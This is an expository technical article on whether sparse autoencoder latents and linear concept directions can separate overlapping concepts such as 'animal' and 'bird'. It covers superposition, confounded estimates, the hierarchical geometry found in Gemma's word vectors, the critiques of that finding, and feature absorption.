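# Sparse autoencoder features and linear concept directions: can overlapping concepts be separated?

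## Two ways to find a concept in a model's activations, and what overlap does to each

Sparse autoencoders and linear concept directions are two methods for locating concepts inside a neural network, usually a language model. Both treat the network's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for directions that correspond to concepts. A researcher estimates a concept direction by choosing a concept in advance, such as "bird", collecting examples with and without it, and computing a single vector. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands or even millions of vectors at once without labels, and people work out afterwards what each one represents. Researchers use both methods to monitor models, alter what they write and study how they compute.

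Both methods have difficulty with related concepts. The vectors for "animal" and "bird" often point in similar directions, and researchers disagree about whether either method then yields two distinct, usable concepts or a blend. Some of this disagreement is about terminology, because "overlap" can refer to the geometry of the vectors or to the statistics of the text, and researchers who say they have separated two concepts may have done quite different things.

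### Features as directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds, for every token, a list of numbers called an activation vector, h. The model's design fixes the length of this list, d, often at a few thousand. The *linear representation hypothesis* is a conjecture about how such vectors carry meaning. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as a weighted sum:

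h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Each f is the value of a feature, a variable that the model itself represents, such as "is about an animal". Each w is that feature's direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the hypothesis requires only the step from feature values to the activation vector to be linear, so a feature can depend on the text in a complicated way.

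A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of these also picks up the others. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement *superposition* and the unwanted pickup *interference*. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (rarely active), the network represented more of them and let their directions overlap. Sparse features are rarely active on the same input, so interference is rare, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of it.

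The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Fitting many directions into the same space need not, by itself, produce large values. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, puts the cosine of two unrelated directions at about ±0.017 in a model with seven billion parameters. Related concepts have much larger values, which need another explanation. Part of it may be that this overlap helps the network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that small networks trained on word lists learned overlapping directions for words that occur together, so that "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas".

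### A dictionary learned without labels

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, one can try to find the directions by asking which set of vectors reproduces a large sample of activations with only a few in use at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this with two maps. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, here with simplified symbols:

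z = ReLU(E(h − μ) + β)

ĥ = Dz + μ

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector μ from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix E, adds the biases β, and sets negative values to zero (ReLU). The resulting vector z has one entry per *latent*, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each firing latent's value by that latent's column in the matrix D and sums the results to give ĥ, an approximation of the original activation. The columns of D are the *dictionary*. By convention they have length 1, so the entries of z give the amount of each direction in ĥ.

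Training adjusts E, D and the constants to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latent values. It pushes most of them to zero, but it also shrinks the rest. Suppose a single latent, with value z, reconstructs an activation of size 5. The loss is then (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2, so the latent's value is λ/2 too low. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents, zeroes the rest and drops the penalty. The average number of active latents, known as L0, then equals k. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

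Fixing the number of active latents also has a drawback for related concepts. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) note in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that if "yellow shovel" activates a latent that "shovel" did not, a TopK autoencoder must switch off another latent, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

The decoder's output has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, so researchers hope that the dictionary columns match the features' directions. Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction rather than the match itself, and more than one dictionary may achieve such reconstruction unless certain mathematical conditions hold. Bolik and colleagues therefore use "feature" for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a learned unit that may or may not encode it.

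The experimenter chooses the dictionary size, and dictionaries have grown quickly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's announcement of the work mentions 512 neurons and more than 4,000 features. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Neither dictionary size is a count of the concepts in the model, because several latents can represent the same concept.

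Researchers label a sparse autoencoder's latents after training it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for latents learned from vectors for scientific abstracts. A language model wrote a label for each latent after seeing the five abstracts on which it fired most strongly and others on which it did not fire. A second language model then used the label to predict whether the latent would fire on unseen abstracts. This kind of procedure tests whether a label fits a latent, but not whether the dictionary has a latent for every concept a researcher cares about.

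### A direction estimated from labels

The simplest concept direction is a *difference in means*:

Δ = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

A concept's direction depends heavily on the examples without the concept. Gangloff collected up to 90 texts for each of 201 mathematical concepts and subtracted the average over all the concepts, because vectors built against one baseline corpus share a large common component. This component can make unrelated concepts look similar. For example, if two concept vectors share a component of length 3, and their remaining parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to it and to each other, their cosine is 9/10.

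The other common estimate comes from a *probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations. A logistic-regression probe scores an activation h as r·h + t, where r is a vector of weights and t is a constant, and converts the score into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training chooses r and t to make the labels as probable as possible. The vector r can then serve as the concept's direction.

The difference in means, Δ, describes how activations move when the concept appears, whereas the probe's weights describe how best to tell the two groups apart. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the best probe's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. This probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, so it can point in a very different direction from Δ.

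Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) generalize this distinction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. In their framework, each feature has a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation, and a probe vector, which reads the feature's value. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's decoder column is its representation vector and its encoder row is its probe vector. Garg and colleagues remark that researchers have been confused about which is the "true" direction. A fair comparison between the two methods matches decoder columns with differences in means, and encoder rows with probes.

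### Co-linearity, correlation and hierarchy

Two vectors are *co-linear* when their cosine similarity is near 1 or −1. This depends somewhat on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying a linear transformation to a model's word vectors, then undoing it in the weights that follow, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The cosines would generally change. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces (2026)* concludes that overlap between features depends on the chosen metric, so a cosine of 0.6 has no absolute meaning.

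Two concepts are *correlated* when they occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Correlation in the data does not determine the angle between the concepts' directions. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, statistically independent features sometimes had exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, because storing them that way used fewer dimensions. Two concepts that usually occur together can also have perpendicular directions.

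*Parent and child* concepts are related by logic. Every bird is an animal, so whenever the child is present, the parent is too. In ordinary text this produces an asymmetric correlation, in which the probability of "animal" given "bird" is 1, while the probability of "bird" given "animal" might be a tenth. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot be used to tell which concept is the parent.

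Gangloff tested concept vectors on mathematics, where hierarchies are exact (every ring is a group under addition, for instance), by comparing the vectors of 101 mathematical structures with the graph of which structure includes which. The vectors reflected how close two structures were in the graph, but not which included the other. The model's activations did contain some information of this kind, since a probe could detect whether a given object was an instance of a given structure. Simple word statistics of the example texts matched the closeness of structures at least as well as the concept vectors did, and once Gangloff removed what those statistics explained, the vectors no longer reflected closeness. Some of the geometry that researchers find between related concepts may therefore come from the vocabulary of those texts.

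### How correlation creates overlap in an estimate

A small calculation shows the mechanism. Let a and b be two features with perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the true cosine is 0. Suppose b occurs on 80% of the inputs that contain a and on 10% of the rest. The average activation with a is then a + 0.8b, plus whatever all inputs have in common, and the average without a is 0.1b plus the same common part. Subtraction gives

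Δ = a + 0.7b

The length of this vector is √(1 + 0.49) ≈ 1.22, and its cosine with b is 0.7/1.22 ≈ 0.57. The estimate for b is also skewed: if half of all inputs contain a, the difference in means for b is about b + 0.71a. The cosine between the two estimates is then 0.94. A researcher who looked only at the estimates would conclude that the model represents the two concepts in nearly the same direction, although their actual directions are orthogonal.

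A probe can avoid this problem, but only when the activations have no noise. The direction a then separates the two groups perfectly, and b adds nothing to the prediction. With noise, b helps predict a, so training will put some weight on it. Under the same assumptions, 89% of inputs with b contain a, compared with only 18% of inputs without b. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement (2025)* describes the same weakness in classifier-based directions, which researchers usually fit one concept at a time. The level of correlation that does harm depends on the set-up. In *From Isolation to Entanglement (2025)*, probes held steady up to correlations of about 0.5, and the correlation in the example above is 0.7.

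The effect occurs with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. *ICON decomposition (2026)* summarises an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues, who found that the beard and necktie directions nearly coincided and that steering an image generator towards neckties also produced facial hair such as moustaches.

One remedy is to estimate all the directions together. In the example, regressing the activations on both labels at once recovers a and b exactly, because it attributes to each label only the change that the other cannot account for. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) tested this on 256 visual concepts, using vectors from a model that matches images with text. The typical overlap between directions (the root mean square of the cosines) was 0.171 with differences in means and 0.111 with joint regression, so about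 a third of the overlap came from using differences in means. Some of the rest may still be confounding, since a regression can adjust only for labelled concepts. Zhou and Gerych reduced the overlap further, to 0.057, by training an extra network to push the directions apart, but this changes the representation, so the result no longer describes the original one.

On images of unfamiliar objects, the contaminated directions, found by differences in means, still ranked a picture with the concept above one without it more often than the fully trained system did (90.7% of the time, against 86.8%). A necktie detector that also responds to beards works well as long as neckties and beards keep appearing together.

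### What real overlap costs

Now suppose that the overlap is genuine. Two features have directions u and v of length 1 with cosine c, and the activation is h = xu + yv plus noise. The task is to read off x, the amount of the first feature. The dot product of h with u gives x + cy, so the second feature leaks in. Shi and colleagues call this leakage *cross-talk*. A different readout removes it:

r = (u − cv)/(1 − c²)

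The readout direction has a dot product of 1 with u and 0 with v, so it recovers x exactly, whatever the value of y. However, it also multiplies noise that is equally strong in all directions by its length, 1/√(1 − c²).

| Cosine between the two directions | Noise amplification | Increase in noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 50 |

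Overlap of the size that researchers commonly worry about therefore makes concepts harder to separate, but not impossible. The penalty is modest at a cosine of 0.75 and becomes prohibitive only close to 1. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, yet each feature reads out perfectly because the cat probe is perpendicular to the happy vector and the happy probe to the cat vector. They also prove that a model could in principle store a very large number of features along nearly parallel directions and still read all of them linearly. However, the construction needs long vectors. When both representation and probe vectors must have a length near 1, accurate readout forces the directions of different features towards right angles. Limiting vector length also limits how much amplification the system can use, so the theorem and the table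 describe the same constraint.

The discussion so far concerns linear readouts. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is slightly more powerful because it can set small or negative values to zero. Shi and colleagues analyze the extreme case of two features stored as exact opposites in one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, each present independently with probability p. No linear readout can explain more than half of either feature's variance. A ReLU readout assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second, and fails only when both are present. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99% when p is 0.01. This works for opposites, but at a cosine of +1 both features push the activation the same way, and if they are equally strong, no readout can determine which one was present.

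Steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model writes, reverses some of these conclusions. Adding the true direction u raises x and leaves y unchanged, however large the cosine, provided the later layers read the second feature with a readout that cancels the first. At c = 0.9, the clean readout r equals 5.3u − 4.7v, so adding it lowers the second feature almost as much as it raises the first. Adding the confounded estimate from the earlier example, a + 0.7b, instead raises the companion concept substantially. The best vector for detecting a concept can therefore be a poor one for producing it, and a researcher who makes two directions perpendicular "to separate them" may improve one use at the expense of the other.

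### Three meanings of "disentangled"

When researchers write that a method has disentangled two concepts, they may mean any of the following.

*Recovery* means that the method has found each feature's own direction, ignoring length. The natural test is the cosine between the estimated and true directions. We know the true directions in synthetic data but not in trained language models, so the evidence for recovery in real models is always indirect.

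*Detection* means that a concept's score rises when that concept is present and does not respond to a neighbouring concept. A fair test for "bird" must include texts about other animals, because a detector that fires on all animals would still do well if the only other texts were about bridges. Successful detection does not show that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues warn that many properties of the input can be read linearly even from networks with random weights.

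*Steering* means changing one concept in the output without changing the other or spoiling the text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) recommends editing latents in a way that preserves the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The new activation is then h + D(z′ − z), where h is the original activation, D is the dictionary, and z and z′ are the latent values before and after the edit. Changing a single latent therefore adds a multiple of its dictionary column to the activation, which is the same operation as adding a multiple of a difference in means. Successful steering does not prove that the model normally uses the edited direction, because an edit can change a model's answer through a route that the model had not been using before the intervention, as in an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that the paper describes.

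A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Zhou and Gerych's study, the group means were the best detectors but had the most overlap. With Gangloff's mathematical vectors, inserting one sentence about a concept moved the concept's score by 0.15 standard deviations, and a language model judge detected the difference. Steering along the concept's vector moved the score further, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected no more of the concept in the text than before.

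The tests for detection and steering need one change for a parent and child concept, such as "animal" and "bird", because the two are not supposed to be independent. Steering text towards "bird" should also make it more about animals, so that increase should not count as a side effect. An increase in text about birds when steering towards "animal" should still count as one.

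## Animal and bird in Gemma's word vectors

The last step of a language model, which turns an activation vector into a prediction of the next word, gives one reason to expect related concepts to overlap. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) required that steering the output towards animals should not favour birds over mammals. They proved that the vector for "bird" must then equal the vector for "animal" plus a remainder at right angles to it, and they looked for this structure in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. If they are right, the two vectors overlap even in a model that distinguishes the two concepts perfectly.

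### Word vectors and whitening

Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and each token y has an output vector γ(y), its *unembedding*, of 2,048 numbers. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its unembedding with the final activation λ, and it converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y) ∝ exp(λ·γ(y))

The log odds between two words are therefore the difference between their scores. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the log odds of y₁ against y₀ by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), regardless of the preceding text.

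Because angles depend on the choice of coordinates, Park and colleagues first *whiten* the word vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This transformation subtracts the average word vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Transforming the activations to match leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues aim to make the vectors for unrelated concepts perpendicular. For example, the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to are unrelated because a writer can choose them independently.

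### What steering towards "animal" may change

In the paper's definition, a vector represents "animal" only if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely without affecting concepts that vary independently of "animal" or choices within the category, such as bird versus mammal. A vector that affected choices within the category would represent a mixture of "animal" and something more specific.

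For single words, this means steering towards "animal" cannot change the odds of "owl" against "dog", so every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. By the same argument, all words outside the category share a dot product with the animal vector, and a suitable choice of origin makes that dot product zero. Park and colleagues then scale the vector so that its dot product with each animal word equals the vector's squared length.

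Call the animal vector a and the bird vector b. The theorem states that

a·(b − a) = 0

The theorem, a·b = ‖a‖², has a short derivation if b is the average of the bird words' vectors. Each bird word is an animal word, so its dot product with a is ‖a‖². Their average, b, therefore has the same dot product with a. The general proof treats b − a as the contrast between birds and other animals, which steering towards "animal" must leave unchanged.

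The overlap between the two concepts follows in one step:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖) = ‖a‖/‖b‖

If the animal vector has length 6 and the bird vector has length 8, their cosine is 0.75. The remainder b − a has length √(64 − 36) ≈ 5.3 and a cosine of 0 with the animal vector. A child's vector is always longer than its parent's, and the overlap is greatest when the child adds little to the parent. These lengths are only illustrative, but they show what each vector would do to the scores of three words in the ideal case:

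| Word | Adding the animal vector | Adding the bird vector | Adding the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | +36 | +64 | +28 |
| dog | +36 | 0 | −36 |
| spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering with the bird vector makes "owl" more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "spoon", even though the bird vector has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the animal vector. Vectors that overlap this way can still steer precisely.

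Park and colleagues nevertheless warned that sparse autoencoder latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would be "strongly co-linear, and potentially difficult to disentangle". They said the animal vector and the remainders would separate cleanly and be just as interpretable. They did not train an autoencoder to check this. By the calculation in the previous section, reading out two features with a cosine of 0.75 amplifies noise by a factor of only 1.5, so the overlap alone is not a severe obstacle.

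The remainder also differs in meaning from the bird vector. It stands for "a bird rather than another animal", and adding it alone makes "dog" less likely than "spoon". A dictionary of remainders would therefore separate the directions partly by changing the concepts. It would also need two active latents for a bird where the overlapping dictionary needs one, so a sparsity penalty discourages it. The same pressure towards fewer active latents causes absorption, in which the animal latent fails to fire on birds.

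The theorem does not determine the angle between siblings such as bird and mammal. Park and colleagues expect their vectors to be similar because both contain the animal vector. The remainders left after subtracting the animal vector are perpendicular to it but need not be perpendicular to each other. If four equally large groups make up all the animals and each concept vector is an average of word vectors, the four remainders sum to zero. If they also have equal lengths, the average cosine between two of them is −1/3.

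### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each concept's word list contains every word at or below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

They estimated each vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which a concept's words have high and nearly equal scores:

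direction ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E[g_w]

Here E and Cov are the average and covariance of the vectors for the words on the concept's list. The vector's length is the words' average score along this direction. A plain average of the word vectors gave more variable scores.

Park and colleagues first tested whether such vectors exist. They estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words, then scored the other 30% by dividing each word's dot product with the vector by the vector's squared length. In theory, words with the attribute should score 1 and the rest 0. For most concepts, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Gemma's animal words, including those not used to estimate the vector, therefore share a component.

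However, words for other animals would test the bird vector more strictly than random words do. Concepts that share a parent category, such as bird and mammal, had similar vectors in Gemma, as Park and colleagues expected. This suggests that mammal words score above zero on the bird vector, so the zero for "dog" in the table above is probably too low.

The second test was steering. Park and colleagues took the difference between two concept vectors, scaled it to length 1 and calculated how adding it would change the log odds between words:

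| Steering direction | Average change for that contrast | Contrast within the target category | Average change for that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 | crystal → food | 0.38 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 | athlete → player | −0.15 |

Steering from plants to animals thus multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word barely change on average. The effect on individual mammal and reptile pairs varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.22 in log odds, or a factor of about three in the odds. The researchers estimated these vectors from complete word lists, so the test words had helped determine the vectors. The effect on log odds is a dot product, so the table is another measurement of the same geometry and involves no generated text.

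The last test checked the theorem itself by measuring the cosine between the parent vector and the remainder, which was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in a second model, LLaMA-3-8B. The result depends on whitening, because the cosines were no longer close to 0 when the vectors were centred but not whitened. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which builds this geometry into an autoencoder, similarly reports no meaningful features from unwhitened word vectors.

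### Does the same geometry appear for nonsense?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality is a trivial result of whitening and high dimension. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B, and whitening also pushes word vectors towards right angles. Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on invented categories of unrelated words. An earlier version of the work, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, has one that includes "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories showed the same orthogonality as the animals, and so did animal categories with random, untrained word vectors.

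They also found that joy words were roughly perpendicular to the sadness vector, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This example is less damaging because Park and colleagues' theory predicts that words outside a category score zero on its vector, rather than below zero. In their theory, the difference between the joy and sadness vectors represents the opposition between the two.

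High dimension alone cannot explain a cosine of 0 between a parent vector and the remainder (child − parent). If the child and parent vectors are unrelated, perpendicular and of equal length L, the dot product of the parent with the remainder is −L², and the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random concept, the cosines likewise moved far from 0. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call that contrast largely trivial, because it follows from the random vector having nonzero length. The control shows that a real parent overlaps with its child and a random one does not, but it does not explain the difference.

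The overlap may come from the word lists. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are all perpendicular to each other. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". If each token vector has length 1 and each concept vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3, with a squared length of 1/3. Its dot product with the lant vector is also 1/3, so the remainder (lant minus blegg) is perpendicular to the blegg vector, as the theorem requires. (Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, for which this fails.) Both categories are meaningless, but the cosine between their vectors is 0.58 because token a is in both averages.

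Park and colleagues had also found, in their own control, that parents and remainders were still perpendicular with shuffled vectors and complete word lists. They therefore repeated the test with 70% of each list, drawing the words separately for parent and child so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0 for Gemma's real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

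A calculation with averages of random vectors gives the same number. A random word scores on the parent vector only if it was in the parent's sample. About 30% of the child's words were not in that sample, so the child's average score is 0.7 of what the theorem requires. If the child has half as many words as the parent, the expected cosine is −0.24. The shortfall disappears in Gemma because animal words outside the sample score nearly as high as those inside it.

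The objection is therefore right about complete word lists, where perpendicular remainders are not evidence about meaning. It does not explain the results for held-out words or the similarity between siblings, which disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. Shared words cannot produce that similarity, because bird and mammal words are on separate lists. The evidence for a common animal component is stronger than the evidence that Gemma arranges hierarchies in any special way.

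### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler source for that common component. They measured how often pairs of nouns appear within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia, relative to chance. This measure fell by about 70% with each additional step between the nouns in the WordNet hierarchy. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism".

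They then asked how this pattern would arrange the word vectors in word2vec, an older method that learns vectors from word co-occurrence. For an idealised, symmetric hierarchy, they proved that the main directions of variation capture coarse distinctions first and finer ones later. In a small hierarchy of organisms, a word's position along the first direction depends only on its level in the hierarchy. The second direction separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They tested this prediction on thousands of 15-word hierarchies from WordNet. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma's word vectors matched it much better than shuffled vectors did.

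Nava and Wyart also built artificial word vectors from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone, without a language model. Park and colleagues' method, applied to these vectors with 70% samples, again gave cosines close to 0 between parents and remainders. These cosines varied more than Gemma's and were not exactly 0 even in theory.

Symmetry explains why the remainder is nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent. When concept vectors are averages, the two are perpendicular if the child's words are, on average, as similar to the parent vector as all the parent's words are. Siblings in a symmetric hierarchy are equally similar to the parent vector, so this condition nearly holds. It doesn't hold exactly because the word "animal" is on the parent's list but not the child's. For a parent with two children, each with two children of its own, the fitted curve gives a cosine of −0.02 between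 the remainder and the parent.

Park and colleagues derived this geometry from what a well-behaved steering vector should do, but a model could acquire it simply because related words appear in similar contexts. Perpendicular remainders therefore do not show that the model computes with separate variables for "animal" and "bird". The steering arithmetic holds either way, because adding a vector with equal dot products for bird and mammal words leaves their relative odds unchanged.

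### Why a model might benefit from overlap

The toy networks of Prieto and colleagues, in which "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", suggest why training might keep such overlap instead of removing it. Each network compresses a list of the words present in a passage and reconstructs word i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + βᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other words, fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is a bias. If words i and j usually occur together, a positive dot product between their vectors adds to the right answer. When j appears without i, a negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false signal.

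Overlap also allows smaller weights. Giving each of V words its own vector of length about 1 makes the total squared length about V. If the words' correlations mostly lie in m dimensions, a network can reconstruct them with a total squared length of about m. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 words and saw clear clusters of related words with 200 dimensions. The clusters faded with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a smaller experiment with 12 features, the overlap vanished once the network had a dimension for each feature.

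The effect on separability differed from word to word. No two month vectors were perpendicular, yet a linear readout explained 98% of the months' variance. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, the network explained more than half of the variance in ordinary passages but almost none when each word appeared alone, so it was reconstructing them largely from the other words in the passage. A detector for "Beatles" in such a network would partly detect the word's usual context, and a better estimate of the direction could not fix that. However, these networks reconstruct unordered lists of words, and it is still a conjecture that Gemma's animal and bird vectors overlap for the same reason.

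### Hierarchies in the hidden layers

All of Park and colleagues' results concern the final layer, where the unembeddings define the whitening. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs do not extend to earlier layers, where researchers usually train sparse autoencoders. Nava and Wyart tested the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model and found much less of the coarse-to-fine pattern, though still more than in shuffled vectors.

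Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to hidden activations for mathematical concepts, and orthogonality did not hold. Gangloff notes that these concepts have multi-token names and are defined by texts. The choice of examples may also matter. In WordNet, every bird word is also on the animal list. Gangloff used a separate set of texts for each concept, so a text about rings did not count as a text about groups. The measured overlap between a parent concept and its child can depend on whether the parent's examples include the child's.

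A different method does find usable hierarchies in hidden layers. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied four models and five domains, including places and organisms. They used a linear map to approximate how a model gets from a child, such as "Tokyo", to its parent, "Japan". Inverting the map gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others, so European places could help estimate a map for Asian ones.

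On Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time, compared with 40% for averages of the children's activations. The researchers then subtracted the original parent's direction and added another parent's. This made the new parent more likely than the original in 56% of cases, compared with 16% for the averages and 0.14% for random directions.

Some edits also carried over to higher levels. For example, changing the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also changed the model's answers about its region to Northern Africa and its continent to Africa. Among edits of places, the continent changed in 63% of cases where it should have and stayed the same in 85% of cases where it should have.

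Sakata and colleagues did not test whether remainders are perpendicular to parents. Their edits exchange one sibling for another, so any component the two share cancels out. The results show that edits can replace Japan with France, but not that they can strengthen "animal" without favouring birds or mammals. Parents were also easier to identify than to change. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the correct parent 80% of the time, but edits succeeded in only 12% of cases.

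## A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short"

Park and colleagues did not test their prediction that latents for "animal" and "bird" would overlap. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data in which one feature (the child) implies another (the parent). The two latents did overlap. More seriously, the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. Chanin and colleagues called this *absorption* and then found it in language models, where a latent for "starts with S" fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short".

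### A dictionary trained on four features

The artificial activations had 50 dimensions and were built from four features, whose directions had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. Each activation was the sum of the directions of the features present in it. One feature was present in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations.

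When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Each dictionary column matched one feature's direction, and each latent fired exactly when its feature was present. The researchers then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one. It still occurred in 5% of inputs, but only when the parent was present too. With u for the parent's direction and v for the child's, the two relevant latents changed as follows:

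| | Parent latent fires on | Its column | Child latent fires on | Its column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | every input with the parent | u | every input with the child | v |
| Child occurs only with parent | inputs with the parent but not the child | u | every input with the child | (u + v)/√2 |

The autoencoder still recovered the other two features perfectly. The true directions u and v are perpendicular, but the parent's and child's columns now have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so training the dictionary produced all of this overlap.

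The child's new column has the same form as Park and colleagues' bird vector, which is the animal vector plus a perpendicular remainder. The absorbed dictionary therefore recovers the directions of the concept vectors for "animal" and "bird" exactly. Without absorption, the child's column would be only the remainder. The animal latent, however, fails as a detector of animals because it does not activate on birds. Adding the animal column to an activation would still steer towards animals, but switching off the animal latent would have no effect on text about birds.

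Whether this counts as an error depends on what the true features are. Leaving aside the two independent features, every activation in the experiment is 0, u or u + v. These activations fit two descriptions equally well: a parent feature with direction u that sometimes occurs with a child feature with direction v, or two features that never occur together, with directions u and u + v. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as converting the first arrangement into the second. Chanin and colleagues could call it a mistake because they had generated the data themselves and so knew the true features.

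### Why the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly, so the sparsity penalty decides between them. In the clean dictionary, the parent latent has the value 1 on 25% of inputs and the child latent has the value 1 on 5%. The expected sum of latent values is

0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

In the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent fires only on the 20% of inputs that contain the parent alone. The child latent fires on 5% and needs the value √2, because its column has length 1 and must reproduce u + v, which has length √2. The expected sum is

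0.20 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27

Absorption thus cuts this part of the penalty by about a tenth at no cost in accuracy.

Chanin and colleagues also give a general proof, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 measures the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder row | Dictionary column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | u − δv | u |
| Child latent | v | v + δu |

If only the parent is present, the latents are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is u. If both features are present, the parent latent is (u − δv)·(u + v) = 1 − δ and the child latent is v·(u + v) = 1. The reconstruction is then

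(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

which is exact for every δ. The expected sum of the latents is

P(parent alone) + (2 − δ) P(both)

or 0.30 − 0.05δ with the numbers above. Every increase in δ lowers the loss as long as the child ever occurs, so gradient descent has a downhill path from the clean dictionary all the way to the absorbed one.

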